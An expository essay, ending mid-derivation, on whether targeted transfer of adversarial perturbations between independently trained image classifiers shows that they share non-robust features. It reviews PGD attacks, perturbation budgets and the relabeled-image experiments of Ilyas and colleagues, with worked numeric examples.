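# Targeted transfer as evidence that independently trained networks share non-robust features

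## What are targeted transfer and non-robust features?

Someone can use one trained image classifier, the source model, to compute a small change to the pixels of a bus photograph that makes the classifier answer "ostrich". Sometimes a second classifier, the receiving model, also answers "ostrich", even though it was trained separately and played no part in the computation. This is called targeted transfer. The agreement is odd because a person looking at the altered photograph still sees only a bus.

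To explain transfer, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can overturn. They called these patterns non-robust features. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably both pick up such patterns, so a change that manipulates the patterns misleads both networks. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a published debate about the proposal, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the features as "highly predictive but imperceptible to humans".

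That explanation combines three claims: that the two networks have something in common, that it predicts the class of ordinary photographs, and that people cannot perceive it. The first can be true even if one of the others is false. For example, two networks could share a quirk that is useless for classification, or a useful pattern that people can see.

### Classifiers and their losses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, written $x$, and computes a score for each possible class. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one and predicts the class with the highest probability.

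The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong an answer is, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $y$ for the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5, about 4.6 when it is 0.01, and zero when it is 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average loss over a large set of labeled images.

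Much of the evidence about non-robust features comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Restricted ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) created it for *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* because the kind of training they wanted to study was too hard and took too much computation on the full collection. It merges related ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. These vary widely in how many original classes they combine, from five for "cat" to 118 for "dog".

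### Adversarial perturbations

An attack reverses training by holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen label, they searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, had classified correctly so that it labeled each one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

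Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change within that limit. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two measures are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this budget every value may move a little and none may move much.
- The L2 norm is ordinary distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the root. This budget caps the total, so a few values may move a lot if the rest stay put.

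Ilyas and colleagues used L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. Research on transfer now tends to allow larger changes. In their survey *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) follow what they call common practice on ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 16/255, which lets each value change by up to sixteen steps. It is less safe to assume that nobody could notice a change of that size.

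In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes matter, using a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each of the $n$ values moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same arithmetic to apply.

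The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of networks. In its targeted form, with an L-infinity budget, one step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k - \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, t))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $t$ is the class the attacker has chosen. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss for class $t$ rises as that value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The minus sign moves each value in the direction that makes $t$ more probable. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns it to the nearest image within the budget. An untargeted attack replaces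 $t$ with the true label $y$ and the minus with a plus, so the image moves away from the correct class rather than toward a chosen one. With an L2 budget, the step uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length instead of its signs. Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 such steps per image to build their training sets.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that attacks of this type seldom miss a nearby input with much higher loss.

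### What counts as transfer

A perturbed image counts as an untargeted success if the receiving model gives any wrong answer, and as a targeted success only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 pictures of dogs toward "frog", and the receiving model labels 60 of them dog, 30 cat and 10 frog. The untargeted success rate is 40%, and the targeted transfer rate, the share labeled as the chosen class, is 10%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), who were the first to study targeted transfer on ImageNet, called the targeted transfer rate the matching rate in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*.

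Published success rates can measure different things. "Attack success rate" often means the untargeted rate, as in the formula that Wang and colleagues give. The denominator also varies. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability, while some other work uses a joint probability. If an attack fools the source model on 80 images out of 100, and 20 of those 80 also reach the target class on the receiving model, the joint rate is 20% and the rate conditional on success at the source is 25%. The two rates are nearly equal when the attack almost always works on its source model, as PGD usually does on an ordinary network.

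"Independently trained" is an even looser term. At a minimum, it means that two networks have the same design and training images but start from different parameter values, set by different random seeds. It can also mean that they have different architectures, with a different number and arrangement of layers. Liu and colleagues compared five ready-made ImageNet networks that differed in this way, three of them versions of one design (ResNet) at different depths. In the strictest sense, the two networks have no training images in common.

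Szegedy and colleagues tried the last two on MNIST, splitting its training set of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves. They computed perturbations on a small network trained on the first half. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of the perturbed test digits wrong. A network with the original layer sizes, trained on the other half, got 5.9% wrong, compared with about 2.4% under random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly 50%, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused under 3%. So the perturbations still transfer when the training images are completely different, but less strongly. These are untargeted error rates on digits, from networks that are very small by later standards. The two halves of MNIST also come from a single collection, so networks trained on different halves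 can still both learn whatever is typical of that collection.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In everyday speech a feature of an image is something like a tail or an ear. Ilyas and colleagues needed a definition that does not depend on what people find natural, and theirs is very general: a feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a real number. How furry the image looks would be one. So would some weighted sum of pixel values that no person would ever think to compute. For simplicity they work with two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. (The extension to more classes is routine.)

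A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the true label on natural data:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and their labels. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature indicates the correct class, so a positive average means the feature tends to be right.

A feature is *robust* if it stays useful when an adversary alters every image in the worst allowed way:

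$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains all the changes $\delta$ that fit the budget, and "inf" means taking the most harmful one. Because the "inf" is inside the average, the adversary may choose a different change for each image. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, where an attack can shift values by only 0.1. The attack can weaken this feature slightly but can't change its sign.

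A *useful non-robust feature* correlates with the label on natural images but not under the worst allowed change to each image. Its average correlation is clearly above zero before the change and below zero after it, so the feature then points to the wrong class.

Human eyesight enters these formulas only through $\Delta$, because researchers choose small budgets in the hope that people will not notice changes of that size. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the norm and the budget. People may still be able to see a non-robust feature, since the definition requires only that a small change can reverse it. The definition also does not specify how a network stores a feature, which matters for explanations based on superposition (the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions). Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition includes some functions that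 nobody would intuitively call non-robust features.

A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the distinction. Each input has one strong signal, analogous to the visible shape of the animal, which equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each input also has $d$ faint signals, which are noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, toward the correct label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single faint signal has the correct sign about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels nearly all the noise, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

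Now allow an adversary to shift every number by up to 0.06, which is twice the lean and tiny next to the noise. The strong signal hardly notices. The faint ones each move from leaning 0.03 the right way to leaning 0.03 the wrong way, and their average becomes wrong 99.9% of the time. In the terms of the definitions above:

| Feature | Correct on natural inputs | $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ | The same under the worst allowed change |
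| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong signal | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the faint signals | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average of the faint signals predicts the label better than the other feature, but it is less reliable under attack. Ordinary training does not discourage its use, because the loss rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is reliable under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this problem, any classifier with 99% accuracy on natural inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Experiments are needed to show whether real photographs contain anything like the faint signals, since the toy problem cannot.

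### Standard and robust networks

A standard network is trained on ordinary images. A robust network is produced by adversarial training. At every step, an attack such as PGD replaces the training images with the most damaging versions it can find within the budget, while the labels stay correct. Relying on a feature that the attack can reverse then raises the loss, so training pushes the network to stop using that feature.

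The method dates from the mid-2010s, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, still call it the leading defense. Robust does not mean immune, though. Ilyas and colleagues reported these accuracies for their two CIFAR-10 networks, both of the ResNet-50 design, with L2 budgets for the attacks:

| Network | Clean test images | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
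| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The robust network loses more than four percentage points of accuracy on clean images. We would expect this if it had stopped using features that help, as in the toy problem, where a classifier that relies only on the strong signal can reach only 95%. The drop alone is weak evidence, since adversarial training is also a harder optimization problem, which could itself reduce accuracy.

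## Why would the same wrong answer point to a shared feature?

Ilyas and colleagues reasoned from features to transfer: networks that have learned the same brittle patterns will be misled by the same changes. Someone who starts from an observed transfer and infers a shared feature has to run this argument backward. That is harder, because other things can also make two networks give the same wrong answer. The backward version needs four premises:

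1. The attack works on the source model by changing patterns in the image that raise its score for the target class.
2. The receiving model gives the target class because some of the same patterns raise its score for that class too.
3. Both models respond to those patterns because the patterns predict the class in natural images.
4. People cannot perceive the patterns.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a targeted attack is a procedure for raising that score. The other three premises cover sharing, predictiveness and imperceptibility, which are the claims the explanation combines. Transfer is direct evidence only about sharing.

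### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

Untargeted transfer is weak evidence even for sharing, because it only requires the receiving model to be fragile. A perturbation computed on another network might disrupt the texture of a dog's coat just enough that the receiving model scores some other class above "dog". Nothing in the perturbation has to resemble that other class. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, random noise of similar strength caused far fewer errors, so receiving models are not equally fragile in every direction, but they could still be fragile in many.

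Targeted transfer requires more. If the attacker chose "frog" and the receiving model answers "frog", the perturbation has raised that class above "dog" and the eight other classes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, compares this to software, where different programs written in a hurry are unlikely to contain the same bug. However, two programs written from the same faulty specification often do, and separately trained networks usually share training images and a loss, and often have similar designs. A quirk produced by this common setup would make premise 2 true and leave premise 3 false.

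### What chance would produce

If a receiving model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the target class would get 1 in 9 of them (11%) with ten classes and 1 in 999 (0.1%) with a thousand. This baseline is a share of the errors, not of all the images. In the earlier example of 100 dog pictures perturbed toward "frog", the receiving model made 40 errors, and 10 of them were "frog". With ten classes, an even spread would have put only four or five of the 40 errors on "frog". The model therefore chose "frog" more than twice as often as chance would predict, even though the targeted transfer rate, 10% of all the images, is close to the 11% baseline.

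With a thousand classes, a very low rate of targeted transfer can still be well above chance. Liu and colleagues tested perturbations from each of their five ImageNet networks on the other four, using 100 images and targets whose meaning was far from the true class. The target label transferred 0% to 4% of the time for each pair of networks, for a total of 31 hits in 2,000 tries. Evenly spread errors would have produced about two hits at most, and Gaussian noise produced none. The tries are not independent, because every pair used the same 100 images. The result is usually summarized as target labels almost never transferring, but I would not read it as an absence of targeted transfer.

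Errors on ImageNet are spread very unevenly across the wrong classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 perturbed images that had fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% were assigned to one of the top five classes predicted for the unperturbed photograph. One of those five is the correct class, so four wrong classes took 71% of the errors, an average of about 18% each, compared with 0.1% under an even spread. Nearly 85% of the canine images were misclassified as a different kind of canine. An attacker trying to turn a husky into a malamute would therefore often succeed even if the perturbation carried nothing specific to malamutes.

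A network can also assign unrecognizable inputs to one class far more often than to others. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network. Among the cases where it gave some class a probability above 0.5, it chose "frog" 49.7% of the time and never chose airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. Two networks that shared only this skew would still agree at least 31% of the time, nearly three times the even-spread figure, because both would choose "frog" on about a quarter of the images and would sometimes coincide on the other four classes.

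Drawing the target at random removes much of the problem of confusable classes and default answers. If the receiving model's error is unrelated to the target, a target drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes will match it one time in nine, however lopsided the errors are. The problem therefore mainly affects untargeted attacks, where researchers count how often two networks give the same wrong answer, and attacks with hand-picked targets.

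Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran both kinds of attack on three ten-class datasets, with random targets in the targeted case. They sorted the receiving model's errors into "same mistakes", where it gave the same wrong class as the source model, and "different mistakes". Same mistakes were the majority, far above one in nine. (They compared the receiving model with the source model's actual answer, which is the target only when the attack reached it, so the protection that random targets give is not complete here.)

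On STL-10, another set of photographs, networks still made different mistakes in around 20% of cases under a single-step targeted attack, even when they had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes without reducing the different ones. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbed image of a cat can carry some non-robust features of dogs and some of frogs, and that one network gives more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features. This is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with both agreement and disagreement, so the pattern of mistakes cannot confirm it. The evidence has to come from showing that the perturbed images contain features of both classes, which Waseda and colleagues also report.

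Even when targets are chosen at random, an attack with a large budget can draw something that people would recognize. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes perturbations that contain features meaningful to people. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives a milder hypothetical case. An attack that pushes a dog toward "plane" may tint the picture blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. The typical change in Liu and colleagues' experiments was about 23 brightness steps per value, ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of Ilyas and colleagues. If two networks both answer "plane" because of a visible blue tint, they share a predictive feature, but it is one that people can see.

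### One shared direction and two private ones

A small calculation shows how partial sharing produces transfer. Let model $i$ score the target class by projecting the image onto a direction

$$w_i = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,v_i$$

Both models share the direction $u$, while $v_i$ belongs to model $i$ alone. The vectors $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ also have length 1 (since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$), and their overlap is $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0.36$. Suppose that for some image, the target class wins in each model only after a rise of more than 0.3, a threshold I will call the margin.

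The best attack on model 1 moves the image along $w_1$. A step of length $\epsilon$ raises model 1's score by $\epsilon$ and model 2's by $0.36\,\epsilon$. The table also lists two steps that an attacker with more knowledge could take.

| Step | Rise in model 1 | Rise in model 2 | Which models give the target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 along $w_1$ | 0.50 | 0.18 | Only model 1 |
| 1.0 along $w_1$ | 1.00 | 0.36 | Both |
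| 0.5 along $v_1$ | 0.40 | 0 | Only model 1 |
| 0.6 along $u$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | Both |

The models share as much in the top row as in the one below it, but the attack transfers only with the larger budget. To fool model 2, the step along $w_1$ has to exceed $0.3/0.36 \approx 0.83$, nearly three times what model 1 requires. So a failed transfer does not show that two networks have nothing in common. In the top row, model 2's score for the target still rises by 0.18, though this is not visible in its final answer.

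None of these numbers depends on whether $u$ predicts the class, meaning whether $u \cdot x$ tends to be larger for natural images of the target class than for others. Perhaps $v_1$ and $v_2$ provide all the useful information, and natural images hardly vary along $u$. Training would then do little to remove the weight on $u$, because that weight would almost never cause an error on an ordinary photograph. If both models acquired it from something in their common design, attacks would transfer just as well. Transfer alone is therefore evidence that the models share $u$, but it doesn't show whether $u$ predicts the class.

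The definition of a non-robust feature does not close this gap. Any function of the image counts as a feature, including model 1's entire score for the class. That score is useful if the model is accurate and non-robust if an attack can reverse it, so by this definition every accurate but fragile classifier uses a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can satisfy the definition. An attack on the sum changes only the useless part. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the 2019 definition and adds that relevant features must correlate statistically with the data distribution, but such a sum can also meet this requirement. Premise 3 has content only if it is about the part of the feature that the perturbation changes.

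### Agreement from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that models which misclassify an adversarial example often assign it to the same wrong class. They thought this was a serious problem for the view that networks are extremely nonlinear and overfit, because such networks should classify unfamiliar inputs differently from one another.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an experiment in which adversarial examples computed on a deep maxout network were given to two shallow classifiers. One was softmax regression, which computes class scores from weighted sums of the pixels. The other was an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular stored points. Of all the examples that fooled the deep network, softmax regression gave the same wrong class for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of that difference arises because the two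 classifiers made errors at different rates. When both the deep network and the shallow classifier were wrong, softmax regression matched the deep network's answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

Their explanation was that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. Because learning generalizes, a linear classifier has similar weights when trained on different subsets of the data, so the directions that fool it are similar too. An adversarial perturbation only needs to point partly along such a direction and be large enough. The weights of that common linear classifier correspond to $u$ in the example above.

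This account is more similar to the later one than their different vocabularies suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, in the direction given by the sign of the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. The weighted sum is thus a useful feature that a bounded change reverses. People can easily see a shift of a quarter of the brightness range, but they would not readily connect the perturbation with 3s or 7s, so it is incomprehensible rather than imperceptible.

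I think the agreement figures are only suggestive, because the attack was untargeted. Random targets would have helped control for digits that look alike. If an attack on a 4 makes every classifier output 9, part of the reason may be that a 4 looks like a 9. Even so, 84.6% is far above 11%, and Goodfellow and colleagues said that linearity did not account for all of the mistakes that transferred.

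The linear explanation fits larger networks less well. Liu and colleagues compared the loss gradients of their ImageNet networks and found them almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero, even though untargeted attacks transferred readily. Those gradients should line up if the networks all resembled one linear classifier. A cosine close to zero could still reflect some overlap, because an ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. But any such overlap would be much smaller than the cosine of 0.36 in the example.

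The same experiments gave another reason why networks might agree without sharing much. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels each network gave across a plane of altered versions. Depending on the network, the plane contained 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. When an attack can reach so few classes, two networks will give the same wrong label far more often than one time in 999. Along the gradient of a fourth network, the three ResNets all switched first to "orange", an understandable error for an orange-colored fish.

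Two other works give evidence against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more nonlinear along adversarial directions than along random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy problem in which a linear classifier separates two classes perfectly and has no adversarial examples, because following its gradient yields images that people also assign to the other class. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and whether a direction that changes a linear classifier's answer also means something to people depends on the data.

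### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

The example has a single shared direction, but real networks could share many. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many. For a given image, they looked for as many perturbations as possible that are at right angles to one another and each raise the loss enough to cause an error. If the gradient's component along each perturbation must be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's length, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perturbations can fit, because the squares of the components cannot add up to more than the square of the gradient's length. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1, there is room for up to 100 perturbations.

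In a test with two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 such directions per image fooled the source model, and 24.87 of them also fooled the receiving model. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source model 99% of the time and the receiving model 89%. A pair of convolutional networks, a type better suited to images, had much less overlap, with 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferring. These were untargeted attacks with an L2 budget of 5, which is about 46 brightness steps per pixel if spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels. The result shows that many large disturbances fool both networks, but not whether the networks give the same wrong answer.

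Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far one must move from an image before each model changes its answer. When they started from an undefended network on MNIST, the average distance along the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 therefore goes well past both. More surprisingly, the boundaries were also close together along directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to a real digit of another class. This suggests that the models may share more than a few brittle patterns and compute similar functions everywhere near the data.

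Their most useful experiment for premise 3 used no source model. They averaged the 3s and the 7s separately, then moved each digit a distance of 4 toward the other class, along the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

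The direction between two class averages correlates with the label by construction, so the feature is predictive here. The drop in accuracy shows that all four models are sensitive to it, the convolutional network least. The correct digit stayed obvious, but a faint "ghost" of the other digit was visible in some images. With only two classes, every wrong answer is the target class, so this experiment, unlike a ten-class test, cannot separate fragility from a specific response to the other class.

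A predictive feature is not necessarily shared either. Tramèr and colleagues altered the same digits so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. The product of the two pixels then gives the class perfectly, but a linear model cannot use that product, while a quadratic model can. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterward, each model was still easy to fool, but the attacks no longer transferred, because only the quadratic model had come to depend on the two pixels. In their reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues allow that some architectures may be unable to learn a useful non-robust feature that exists in the data.

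### Two worlds

In the same reply, Engstrom and colleagues describe two "worlds" to which adversarial examples might belong. In World 1, a classifier puts a large weight on a direction that has no bearing on the class of natural images, and an attacker shifts the image slightly one way or the other along it to get either answer. In World 2, the classifier relies on a direction that helps it classify natural images, and the attacker reverses that signal.

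In World 1 adversarial examples are defects, and better training might remove them, for example by reducing overfitting. In World 2 a network without those defects would still be vulnerable, because using the brittle signal lowers its loss.

It is tempting to add that attacks transfer in World 2 and fail to transfer in World 1. But a meaningless sensitivity can be private to one network or common to many, so there are three cases to tell apart:

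| | Targeted transfer | A new network trained only on relabeled adversarial images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningless direction, private to the source model | No better than chance | Fails on clean images |
| Meaningless direction, common to both models | Above chance | Fails on clean images |
| Useful direction, common to both models | Above chance | Recognizes clean images |

Transfer cannot exclude the middle case, which could arise from a common design or from the way networks store what they learn. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) investigates whether attacks exploit the interference that results when a network packs many features into few dimensions. The right-hand column does separate this case from World 2. A network that learned only a meaningless direction from the relabeled images would have no basis for classifying ordinary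 ones, but the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabeled images classified ordinary images well above chance.

Nakkiran argues that the worlds can also coexist in one network. He pictures the gradient as the sum of a component that carries features of the target class and a random component that does not, and PGD steps along both. An ordinary attack in the worked example does the same when it moves along $w_1$. If $v_1$ predicts nothing, a step along $v_1$ alone would be a model-specific adversarial example. Nakkiran found a way to build attacks of roughly that kind on real networks.

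## Can a network learn the true classes from adversarial images with wrong labels?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns behind transfer predict the classes of ordinary photographs. To build a training set in which only those patterns were meant to predict the label, they perturbed each training image toward a target class and replaced its true label with the target's. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels.

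On clean CIFAR-10 images, the new network was 63.3% accurate in one version of the experiment and 43.7% accurate in a stricter version. Guessing would be 10% accurate in both.

### Building the relabeled images

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images with their correct labels. This standard network is the source model.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
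3. Run 100 steps of PGD on the image to lower the source model's loss for $t$, keeping the change within an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new ResNet-50 on the saved images in the ordinary way, and test it on clean images with true labels.

A budget of 3, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a Restricted ImageNet image, again changes each value by only about two brightness steps. Each PGD step moves the image by 0.1, so 100 steps are more than enough to reach the edge of either budget, 0.5 or 3, and then search along it for a lower loss.

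In the random-target set, $\hat{D}_{rand}$, each image's target is drawn uniformly at random from all the classes, including the true one. About 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images therefore keep their correct label. These correct labels don't help the new network learn the true classes, because dog pictures are labeled "dog" no more often than "frog" or "ship", so seeing a dog in the picture doesn't help predict the label.

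In the shifted-target set, $\hat{D}_{det}$, the target is always the next class in the dataset's list, and the last class wraps around to the first. On CIFAR-10, every cat is labeled "deer", every deer "dog" and every dog "frog". No label is correct, but the visible object now predicts the label perfectly. A network could do very well on this training set by learning to label dog shapes "frog", and it would then misclassify clean images of dogs.

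Ilyas and colleagues wanted each kind of feature to correlate with the new labels as follows:

| Feature on natural images | Random-target set | Shifted-target set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful and non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Useful and robust | About zero | Negative |
| Not useful | About zero | Anything |

The bottom right entry can be "anything" because a feature that does not predict the class of natural images cannot raise accuracy on them, however well it predicts the training labels. Nobody can edit a photograph's features directly, so the procedure uses a trained network as a stand-in, and the result only approximates the aim described in the table.

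Ilyas and colleagues write that some non-robust features must now correlate with $t$, since the source model strongly classifies each perturbed image as $t$. The attack's success alone does not establish this, because the attack might exploit a sensitivity unrelated to natural images of $t$. Training the new network tests this possibility.

### Accuracy on clean photographs

The new networks' accuracies on the clean test images, with true labels, were:

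| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. For the shifted-target set, however, 10% is too high a baseline. A network that learned only the visible shapes in that set would call nearly every dog a frog and nearly every frog a horse, so its accuracy would be close to zero.

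The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because the classes are so uneven, but the 64.4% accuracy can't come from unequal class sizes alone. The dog class combines 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test images are spread evenly over those 203. However, neither relabeled set gives a network a reason to favor "dog". The random-target set has about equally many images with each label. In the shifted-target set, most images show dogs and carry the label "cat", assuming the classes follow the order in which Ilyas and colleagues list them. A network that always chose the most common label would therefore answer "cat" and be right about 2.5% of the time.

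The accuracy is far below 95.3%, but *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives two reasons not to expect a perfect score even if the perturbations contain useful features. First, adversarial images differ systematically from clean ones, and a network trained on one kind of image usually loses accuracy on another. Second, an attack doesn't have to use every feature of the target class. If changing a few of them is enough to make the source model predict "frog", the new network can learn only those few. In the shifted-target set, the network also learns to associate the visible shapes with the wrong classes.

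The experiment shows that the perturbations contain information about natural classes, but it does not measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from non-robust features. The new network scored 63.3% after training on relabeled images in which the non-robust patterns were exaggerated and no visible pattern reliably predicted the label. Ordinary training images differ in both respects, so the score does not imply that about two thirds of the original network's performance depends on non-robust features.

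### Why the shifted-target set is the stricter test

A small problem with two classes and two input values shows what each set can establish. Let the true label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let every clean input consist of

$$r = y, \qquad n = 0.1\,y$$

The attacker may change each value by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$. The value $r$ is a robust feature, because the worst allowed change only takes it from $y$ to $0.8y$. The value $n$ is non-robust, because the same change takes it from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. On clean inputs, either value alone is enough to identify the class every time.

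Suppose the source model's score for class +1 rises with both values. An attack toward the target $t$ then adds $0.2t$ to each.

With random targets, the perturbed input is $r = y + 0.2t$ and $n = 0.1y + 0.2t$. The target has nothing to do with the true label, so the average of $y \cdot t$ is zero. The covariances with the new label are

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,t] = \mathbb{E}[y\,t] + 0.2 = 0.2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[n\,t] = 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[y\,t] + 0.2 = 0.2$$

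Both covariances were zero before the attack, and the attack raised them equally. The robust value $r$ was supposed to stay uninformative, but a network could now learn something from it. The label is still much easier to read from $n$, whose sign now always matches $t$, than from $r$, whose sign matches it only half the time.

Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the perturbed inputs. Its two weights become proportional to the two covariances and are therefore equal. On a clean input, its score is then proportional to $0.2y + 0.02y = 0.22y$, so it always classifies the input correctly. Ten elevenths of that score come from the robust feature $r$, but an experimenter who saw only the clean accuracy might credit the non-robust feature.

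Engstrom and colleagues describe the same problem with a single feature that separates cats from dogs. Relabeling at random removes its correlation with the label, and the attack then makes the correlation slightly positive. This is called robust feature leakage, and they say that it was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target set. (Gabriel Goh later measured the leakage in the random-target set and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.)

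With only two classes, the class after the true one is simply the other class, so in the shifted-target set $t = -y$. The perturbed values become

$$r = -t + 0.2\,t = -0.8\,t, \qquad n = -0.1\,t + 0.2\,t = 0.1\,t$$

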